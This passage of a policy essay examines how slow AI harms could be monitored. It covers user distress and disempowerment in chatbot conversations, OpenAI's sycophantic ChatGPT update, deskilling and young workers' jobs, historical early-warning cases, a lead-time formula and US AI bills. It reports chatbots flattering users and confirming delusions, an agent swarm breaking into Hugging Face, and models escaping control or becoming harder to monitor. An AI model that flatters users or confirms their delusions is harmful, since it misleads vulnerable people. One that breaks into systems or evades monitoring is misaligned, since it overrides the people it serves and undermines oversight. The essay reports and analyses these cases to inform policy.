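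A tolerance can also make harm look acceptable. In the invented example, the company is fully compliant even though about 5,000 people a week have a crisis conversation. Its lawyers might cite that compliance if a family sued. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, that prohibits some risks as intolerable instead of managing them. The EU's ban on deepfake tools follows similar reasoning, since it would be strange to permit a set number of sexual images of children.

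That objection is convincing when a company can prevent the harm without withdrawing the product. It is weaker for distress among chatbot users, some of whom would be distressed anyway and may be getting help. Current reporting rules effectively allow any amount of this harm as long as no single case qualifies, so a published limit would be stricter. Regulators could lower the limit on a schedule, as governments did with CFCs.

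By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after putting them on the market (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The template could include a baseline and a tolerance. But ordinary chatbots generally don't count as high-risk systems, so the template would not cover the psychological harm that led Gomez and colleagues to propose tolerances.

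## Slow changes in AI users, professional skills and entry-level jobs

A tolerance works only if somebody keeps measuring the same thing in the same way. AI may be gradually changing how its users think, how well professionals work without it, and how many young people get a first job. Researchers have measured all of these, but often only once, and some of the baselines are poor. OpenAI, for example, did not publish an estimate of how many ChatGPT users were in distress until about 800 million people were using it each week. Payroll records on young workers provide a better baseline because they start before ChatGPT's release.

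### Rating 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could push a user in one of these directions.

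A small AI model first filtered out barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Distortion counts as severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information, or if the user systematically hands over moral judgement to the AI or lets it make many decisions in different parts of life.

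Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of these, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. There were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

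The rate varies widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, against less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use. A company that attracted many new programmers could therefore see its overall rate fall without any improvement for people asking about their relationships.

The ratings are also approximate. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level of severity, but moderate and severe are only one level apart.

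### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not use them to look for a trend. They turned to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. (This can't be compared with the 0.076 per cent, which comes from a different sample and counts only severe cases.)

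People started to discuss personal matters more often, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025 fits the timing, but a new model alone should have caused a jump, and the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

It is hard to rule out that the concerning share in the Sharma data rose only because users rated a different mix of conversations. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of those rated. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are concerning and 450 are complaints about errors. If better models cut the complaints to 150, the concerning share rises from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent, with the number of concerning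 conversations unchanged. The data therefore show a change in an indicator, but it is not clear that users were any worse off.

A more robust finding is that people liked these conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and so did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only where users appeared to regret an action or judgment. Like the catch rates of the cod trawlers, user ratings are plentiful and easy to collect but can mislead.

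### What OpenAI was counting

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose an update to ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. In trials, users preferred one version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after users complained. The company later acknowledged that the update could validate doubts and fuel anger, and wrote, "we didn't catch this before launch".

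OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The company therefore had no count of users in distress, although it measured how many people returned each day.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users in a given week, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

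Many of these flags could be false, as with the alarms about GPs, and OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces some false positives. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that the figure does not show whether these people had psychosis, and that research has not established that chatbots cause it. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide, so many of these users might have been ill anyway.

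A comparison over time would be more informative, but OpenAI took its sample after August 2025, by which time it had replaced the old default model with GPT-5, which flattered users less. There is no matching figure for the spring, when the problem was probably at its worst. OpenAI also warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with this one.

Later releases have mostly covered other things. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports 900 million weekly users but gives no new rate of distress. By September, when *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) appeared, OpenAI had more than a billion users. At the old rate, 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the new benchmark grades a model's answers and does not count users in distress. OpenAI does track adoption as a continuing series, described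 in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The teenagers at risk are more likely to be among that 2 per cent, so these figures are reassuring only about the typical teenager.

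The same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and that no parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The testers said some accounts had been linked long enough, and alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

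The evidence of serious harm to individuals is better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm and judged that 102 involved delusions. The reports were voluntary, so they can't show how common such harm is, and about a third mentioned a previous mental illness.

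If OpenAI's 0.07 per cent doubled next year, no published rule would require anyone to respond. Several American states have subpoenaed the company in an investigation into users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), and a California court is coordinating lawsuits over users' mental health. Both are responses to harm that may already have happened. From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will at least provide regular data, though an operator whose chatbot failed to recognise distress would report fewer referrals.

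### Harm across many conversations

Counting bad conversations more accurately might still miss part of the problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the chatbot keeps confirming the same interpretation and adapts to the explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it harder to consider any others.

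A reviewer who reads a single conversation might see little of an AI's effect on a user's beliefs. Suppose, as an invented example, that each conversation raises the odds that a user believes something false by 5 per cent. One conversation raises the chance that the user believes it from 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent, which hardly anyone would object to. Fifty conversations raise it to 56 per cent.

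Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. One example is concluding that a system is safe for long-term use because nobody found an unacceptable answer in a sample. One of the three reasons they give for why such harms get too little attention is that they are harder to see. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record.

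Another difficulty is identifying the cause. A person who becomes lonelier while using a chatbot may be lonelier because of it, or may have turned to it because they were lonely. The third difficulty is measurement. Testing an AI system's answers gives a repeatable score against a clear target. To study the system's effects on people, researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and the average result may hide a group that was harmed.

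*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that pre-launch checks of single answers measure a risk that changes with use. How much harm an answer can do depends on how readily the user doubts it, and users doubt answers less as they come to trust the system. The Claude study has the same limitation because it looked at each conversation in isolation.

Li and colleagues do not claim that repeated use is harmful, and the trials they cite had mixed results. In one, using a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. Another, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that the type of chatbot or conversation they were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonelier people used it more.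 Other studies found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked long-term use to feeling more capable. The research came from Google, and people are bad at noticing when their own judgement gets worse, as the thumbs-up ratings suggest. But it would be odd to dismiss users' accounts of their own lives altogether, and some are probably right.

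Researchers can study whole chat histories on a small scale. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people and found that around half of the logs included discussions of AI sentience. Without similar logs from people who came to no harm, researchers can't easily tell which patterns are warning signs.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that some risks emerge only across separate conversations. ChatGPT can therefore keep short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. The notes cover only those acute dangers, so they would not help someone who slowly stops trusting friends.

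Extending them to slower changes would mean keeping more sensitive information about more people. Li and colleagues recognise that this could turn into surveillance, and would ask for evidence on long-term use mainly for products that people use as a regular adviser or companion.

### Finding polyps without AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals tracked how often each doctor finds at least one before they used AI for this. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to study four Polish centres, which at the end of 2021 introduced AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen.

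They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

Douglas Corley and colleagues found in 2014 that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk that a patient later developed bowel cancer. By that estimate, the six-point fall, if it was real and lasting, would raise the risk by about 20 per cent.

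However, the study was observational, and a loss of unaided skill would not obviously explain one of its other results. In the examinations that used AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they had managed unaided a few months earlier. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have been busier, since the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. There were also only about 34 unaided examinations per doctor after AI was introduced, too few to show whether everyone got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

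Newer experiments isolate the cause better, but they concern learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not work significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

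Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam than those who never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. So there is reasonably good evidence that chatbots can harm learning over short periods, and the harm seems to depend on how the tool is designed.

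Whether losing a skill is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Sharma and colleagues do not count most deskilling as disempowerment, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. If the AI is better than the doctor and always available, the doctor's detection rate without it may matter little. It matters more if the software fails, or if the doctor is supposed to notice its mistakes.

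A hospital that uses AI for every examination also can no longer check how well its doctors perform without it. Its detection rate measures the doctor and the software together, so the rate could be good even if the doctor has become much worse at working alone. Aviation regulators have faced skill loss from automation for longer. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, to keep up their skills.

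### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment has by far the best data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared age groups before and after generative AI spread.

By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. An update in November put the figure at 16 per cent. Among software developers of that age, employment was nearly 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little for either age group.

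A relative fall of 13 per cent compares exposed occupations with others, so it does not mean that 13 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. If employment fell by 9 per cent in exposed occupations and rose by 5 per cent elsewhere, the relative fall would be about 13 per cent (0.91 / 1.05 = 0.87). Much of the fall may also come from reduced hiring, which creates no incident for anyone to report. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, found that companies that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff mainly by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more.

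The cause is disputed. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and advertisements for software jobs were falling before ChatGPT came out that November. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive for them. All of this would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to exclude such explanations by comparing workers within the same company in the same month, so that a shock affecting all of a company's staff equally would cancel out. The result also held when they left out technology companies. This is good evidence against the simplest versions of the objection. But the method would not detect whether a company short of money had cut junior office jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

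Broader studies found much less change. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. These results may be compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of any labour market, so a large fall among them could have little effect on the average.

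*Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. It found tentative signs that young people had become about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but the result was barely statistically significant. Unemployment is a weak indicator here because somebody who gives up looking for work and goes back to university does not count as unemployed.

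The payroll figures show a loss for young people who wanted these jobs, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it. The size of that part is still unsettled, and it affects what a government should do, because a loss caused by interest rates might reverse by itself.

### Fewer computing students

Students seem to be turning away from computer science. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent that autumn, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Enrolment in the field fell by 18 per cent over two years, which implies a drop of about 7 per cent in the first year and a much faster decline in the second. Graduate enrolment fell by 27 per cent over the same two years.

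The headline attributes the fall to AI, but enrolment mainly reflects what students expect of the job market. Those who start a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, and their expectations may be wrong. If AI replaces junior programmers, studying something else is sensible, but if it doesn't, employers may be short of programmers in the 2030s. Some students may have moved to degrees in AI or data science that the statistics classify separately. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, so visa rules could explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrolment.

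Enrolment has therefore clearly changed, but no harm has been demonstrated. The change will also make the jobs data harder to interpret, because from about 2028 there will be fewer young computing graduates, and so fewer in programming jobs, even if employers want as many as before.

### Quantities without a regular series

Nobody is obliged to act on any of these employment figures. The US government measures unemployment every month, but its household survey is too small to reliably track people in their early twenties in single occupations, and the payroll records belong to a private company. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. That question also doesn't cover jobs that companies stop offering.

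Several of the most useful quantities have no regular public series at all:

- the share of chatbot users in distress, by one definition that all the companies use
- what happens to the same users over years, including after they stop
- how well doctors, programmers and other professionals perform without AI
- how many junior posts employers decide not to fill because of AI
- how often people follow an AI's recommendation without checking it.

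The last of these is closest to what the theory of gradual disempowerment describes, and companies could estimate some of it from their own records. Unaided performance is the most urgent to measure, because a baseline requires people who regularly work without AI, and few programmers still do.

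## What separated timely responses from late ones, and what it implies for AI monitoring

In this table of the main cases, the delay is the time from the first clear warning to a serious response, except for Shipman, where it starts on the date when a chart of his patients' deaths would have triggered an alarm.

| Case | Indicator | Baseline | Threshold | Who measured | Who had to act | Action agreed in advance? | Delay |
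|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral Sea | Water level | Readings since 1910 | None | Soviet scientists | Soviet government | No | No effective response in 30 years |
| Shipman | Deaths among one doctor's patients | None | None | Nobody | Health authorities, police | No | Nearly 13 years |
| Bristol | Deaths after heart surgery | National average | None | The surgeons | The hospital | No | About 5 years |
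| Northern cod | Estimated stock | Catch rates from 1978 | None | Fisheries department | Its minister | Partly | 3½ years |
| Somalia 2011 | Rain, food prices, hunger | Fixed scale | Famine criteria | Independent analysts | Foreign donors | No | 11 months |
| Somalia 2017 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | No | Short |
| Jamuna flood 2020 | River forecast | Official danger level | 85 cm above it | Flood service | UN fund | Yes | Same day |
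| British credit | Credit as share of GDP | Moving trend | None until 2010 | Official statisticians | Bank supervisors | No | No response before the crisis |
| Antarctic ozone | Ozone over Halley | Readings since 1956 | None | British scientists | Governments | No | 2 years from publication |
| CFC-11 | Amount in the air | Expected decline | Ban on production | Independent scientists | China | Yes | About 1 year from publication |
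| AI research speed-up | Pace of AI progress | Pace without AI's help | Double | Anthropic, with outside review | Anthropic | Partly | Up to 4 months |
| ChatGPT users in distress | Share of users | None from before mass use | None | OpenAI | Nobody named | No | Unknown |

Four of the ten older cases got a fairly timely response: the 2017 drought in Somalia, the Jamuna flood, the ozone layer and CFC-11. In each, people acted while they could still prevent much of the harm, although tens of thousands of people probably died in the drought and the ozone hole will last for decades.

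### Five explanations

Five factors might separate these four cases from the six late ones. Some of the entries below are judgement calls. Measurement counts as independent if someone other than the body that had to act did the measuring, and a remedy counts as cheap if it cost that body little.

| Explanation | Present in the 4 timely cases | Present in the 6 late cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 4 | 3 |
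| Independent measurement | 4 | 2 |
| Action agreed in advance | 2 | 0 |
| Money or authority already in place | 2 | 5 |
| Cheap remedy | 3 | 2 |

All four timely cases had a fixed baseline, but so did the Aral Sea, where nobody acted on it. Somalia's analysts used the same scale in 2011 and 2017 and got very different responses, so the baseline can't explain that difference. A fixed baseline probably just removes one way to fail. For British credit, it would have given about one more year of warning.

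Independent measurement has the best record of the five. CFC-11 is the clearest example, because governments' own production reports showed nothing wrong. It was not enough in Somalia in 2011, where donors ignored months of independent warnings, or in the case of British credit, where anyone could look up the figures. People who are independent of the regulator can also have a stake in the result. The biologists who challenged the official cod estimates in 1986 worked for inshore fishers, which gave officials an excuse to discount them.

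None of the late cases had a firm agreement on what to do. The closest was the cod fishery's catch policy, which the minister overrode in 1989. The bank capital guide has also had little effect in practice. An agreement seems to help only when the person it binds can't easily set it aside, as at the Jamuna, where the fund paid out on the day the forecast passed the threshold. Even then, the formula can be wrong, as it was in Malawi's drought insurance. But the donors of 2017 and the governments at Montreal responded without an automatic trigger.

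Institutions had the authority to act more often in the late cases than in the timely ones. The Soviet government, the Canadian minister and the managers at Bristol could all have acted at any time. Money set aside for one purpose differs from authority because someone has already accepted the cost. The UN fund had its $5.2 million ready, and Swedish banks had capital to release in March 2020 because the authorities had made them build it up in quieter years.

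Cost alone doesn't explain which responses were timely. A cheap remedy clearly made the ozone treaty easier, but donors acted in time in Somalia in 2017 even though they spent $1.1 billion. The health service acted late on Shipman and Bristol, though it would have cost very little to stop Shipman or send Bristol's babies to another hospital. It also matters whom the remedy hurts. Halting the operations at Bristol was cheap for the health service but damaging to the surgeons' reputations.

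Donors may have responded sooner to Somalia's 2017 drought because they remembered the one in 2011, an explanation that is not on the list. If people take a warning seriously because of a recent disaster, they are less likely to heed warnings about hazards that have not yet caused one.

### What ten cases can prove

Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. That is too few to separate the effect of one factor from the others.

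This pattern could also be due to chance. Six of the ten cases had independent measurement, including all four timely ones. If independent measurement made no difference to timeliness, the chance that all four timely cases would have it is 1 in 14. But it was one of five explanations considered, and if all five factors were irrelevant and unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one would fit this well is 31 per cent.

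The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People study the Shipman case and the northern cod collapse because they ended badly, and anyone who classifies them now knows the outcome. Slow hazards that faded by themselves are missing, as are routine successes that nobody wrote up. A proper test would start with a list of warnings from some past year and follow every one.

Larger studies support some of the explanations better than the table does. The comparison of 288 fisheries supports agreeing rules in advance, and the Nigerian trial supports paying early. The table is more useful for showing that good data, full authority or a cheap remedy alone does not ensure a timely response, since each was present in at least one case where nobody acted for years.

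### Where AI differs

The older institutions mostly monitored things whose nature stayed the same, such as cod, which were the same kind of animal in 1992 as in 1962. AI models change every few months, tests become less useful, and a new model can be harder to monitor than the last. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is much harder to monitor than the company's earlier models.

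Abilities can also appear in jumps. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares this to water freezing, where a gradual change in temperature produces a sudden change in the water. Its example is OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The paper also points out that many products rely on the same few models, so one defect can appear in many products at once. If each sector had its own regulator, each regulator would see only part of the problem.

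AI harms are also harder to sort into types than oil spills or outbreaks. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a disruption to computer systems that weakens safety controls in a biology laboratory. It isn't obvious whether a cybersecurity agency or a biosafety agency should respond. Mengesha also says the companies' policies have no explicit trigger for psychological harm to vulnerable users.

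AI deployments can be easier to reverse than CFC emissions. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within days, as OpenAI did with an update that made its model flatter users, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades. But withdrawal doesn't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, and it gets harder as businesses come to depend on a model.

The speed of change matters most when designing monitoring. During an 18-month delay, the Aral Sea would have lost less than 3 per cent of its surface on average. AI researchers are watching quantities that can grow many times over in that period.

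### The lead-time rule

Suppose an indicator doubles every D months, and a response takes L months from the decision to begin until it works. The indicator is at half the danger level D months before it reaches that level, and at a quarter 2D months before. Going back L months halves it L/D times, so the response must begin no later than when

indicator = danger level × 2^(−L/D)

METR's latest figure for the doubling time of AI time horizons is 3.6 months. At that rate, a response that takes 18 months spans five doublings (L/D = 5), so it has to begin no later than 1/32 of the danger level. The table gives the latest starting point as a share of the danger level.

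| Response takes | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 84% |
| 6 months | 31% | 71% |
| 12 months | 10% | 50% |
| 18 months | 3% | 35% |
| 24 months | 1% | 25% |

L has to include the age of the figures. If a company reports every three months, its newest figure may be three months old. For a response that takes 18 months, L is then 21 months, and the response must begin when the reported figure is 1/57 of the danger level instead of 1/32.

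The result also depends on D. For an 18-month response, the starting point is about 1/20 if the true doubling time is 4.2 months, and 1/64 if it is 3 months. Growth can also speed up or level off, so 1/32 is only a rough guide. Still, an institution that waits until an indicator is halfway to the danger level would have only 3.6 months left for a response that takes 18.

### A time horizon is not a measure of risk

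The rule gives the fraction of the danger level at which to act, but somebody still has to determine the danger level, and nobody knows what it is for time horizons. If the trend continues, the time horizons of public models will grow from 27 hours today to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, in 18 months. That 32-fold increase wouldn't necessarily make the models 32 times as dangerous.

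Risk also depends on who can use a model, what it has permission to do, what safeguards it has and whether anyone checks its work. A model with a 100-hour horizon that can only edit files in a sealed test environment might be safer than one with a 10-hour horizon and access to a hospital's network. If companies gave their existing models more permissions, the risk could double while the horizon stayed the same.

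Many slow harms also depend little on whether an AI can complete long tasks. A chatbot with a short time horizon can still confirm a user's delusion. For these harms the rule needs a different indicator, such as the rate of crisis conversations, with its own doubling time. If that rate doubled only every three years, regulators who need 18 months to respond could wait until it reached 71 per cent of the limit before acting.

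### More lead time, more false alarms

An indicator at 1/32 of the danger level has to double five more times to reach it, and many indicators will stop growing before then. If each doubling has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance of five in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so about two out of three alarms raised at this level would be false. The share of false alarms would be 41 per cent if the chance were 90 per cent, and 97 per cent if it were 50 per cent.

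A one-in-three chance of harm may be enough to justify acting, since that is about the break-even point in the estimate for drought aid in Kenya. But many AI measures would cost more relative to the harm than early drought aid does, and officials who acted at those odds would stop two harmless products for each harmful one and would soon lose their powers.

One solution is to split the response into stages, as the Jamuna scheme did. Suppose hiring staff, writing standards and building tests takes 15 of the 18 months, and imposing restrictions that hurt companies and users takes only the last three. The preparation must still begin at 1/32 of the danger level, but a false alarm at that stage wastes only the preparation. The restrictions can wait until the indicator reaches 56 per cent of the danger level. Under the same 80 per cent assumption, 83 per cent of those later alarms would be real.

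Slowing the growth helps too. An indicator that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21 per cent a month. If a rule limited growth to 10 per cent a month, the doubling time would be about 7.3 months, and a response that takes 18 months could start as late as 1/5.6 of the danger level instead of 1/32. But the rule wouldn't cap the indicator's level, which could still more than triple every year.

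### International assessments

The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. About a hundred experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It summarises the research on what AI can do and what risks it poses, but makes no policy recommendations. The main edition is annual, with shorter updates in between. At the current rate measured by METR, time horizons grow tenfold from one annual edition to the next.

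In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's work. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than for their governments. It reports once a year, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

Both bodies do well on independence, the factor with the best record in the table. They could improve on baselines by publishing the same short list of indicators in every edition, each compared with its value in the first. Neither sets thresholds, and no government has to act on their reports. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels had no power over governments either, but the treaty required governments to reconsider its controls after receiving the panels' reports. There are no binding international controls on AI to reconsider, so the AI panel's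 findings are presented for discussion.

National monitoring has gaps as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared by the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better on setting up institutions than on testing, checking compliance or holding anyone accountable. This resembles Bristol, where each of several bodies thought another was checking the quality of care.

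The World Internet Conference's experts recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate, and pre-set capability thresholds for consequences that may be hard to reverse. This is sensible, but a slow harm can also be hard to reverse, as the collapse of the cod fishery was. Accumulating effects need thresholds too, or monitoring may continue without any adjustment.

### Three bills in Congress

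American politicians have responded mostly to events. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A bill that would let the government shut down risky models followed, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

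*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious bills that were under consideration by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, since revised, covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). All of these developers would have to report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a visibility bill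 at heart", though it also includes an emergency power. Better visibility would have exposed Shipman, but it would not have been enough at Bristol, where people saw the figures and did nothing.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Private verification organisations would do the testing under both MONITOR and FRONTIER.

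The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would address a weakness of Anthropic's threshold, under which the company that has to act also does most of the measuring. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

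SAFE is also the only one that deals directly with the pace of AI research. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. The growth limits would lengthen D in the lead-time rule, but they would need an agreed measure of capability, and current tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress.

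Most of SAFE's measures would start only 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow, time horizons would grow 32-fold at the current rate before those measures applied. If passage took another six months, they would grow about 100-fold. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would be useful if CAISI spent it hiring people and writing standards, but the bill could bring the simplest duties, such as reporting a fixed set of indicators, into force much sooner. The White House seems to work faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

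The legislation outlined in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) would give the government emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately if it poses "a serious and immediate danger". These powers suit a model that is breaking into computer systems, but a gradual harm may never look immediate.

Anthropic's draft bill would set a similar condition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An imminence test makes false alarms rarer, which companies can reasonably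 want, but it allows so little lead time that a response taking even six months would come too late.

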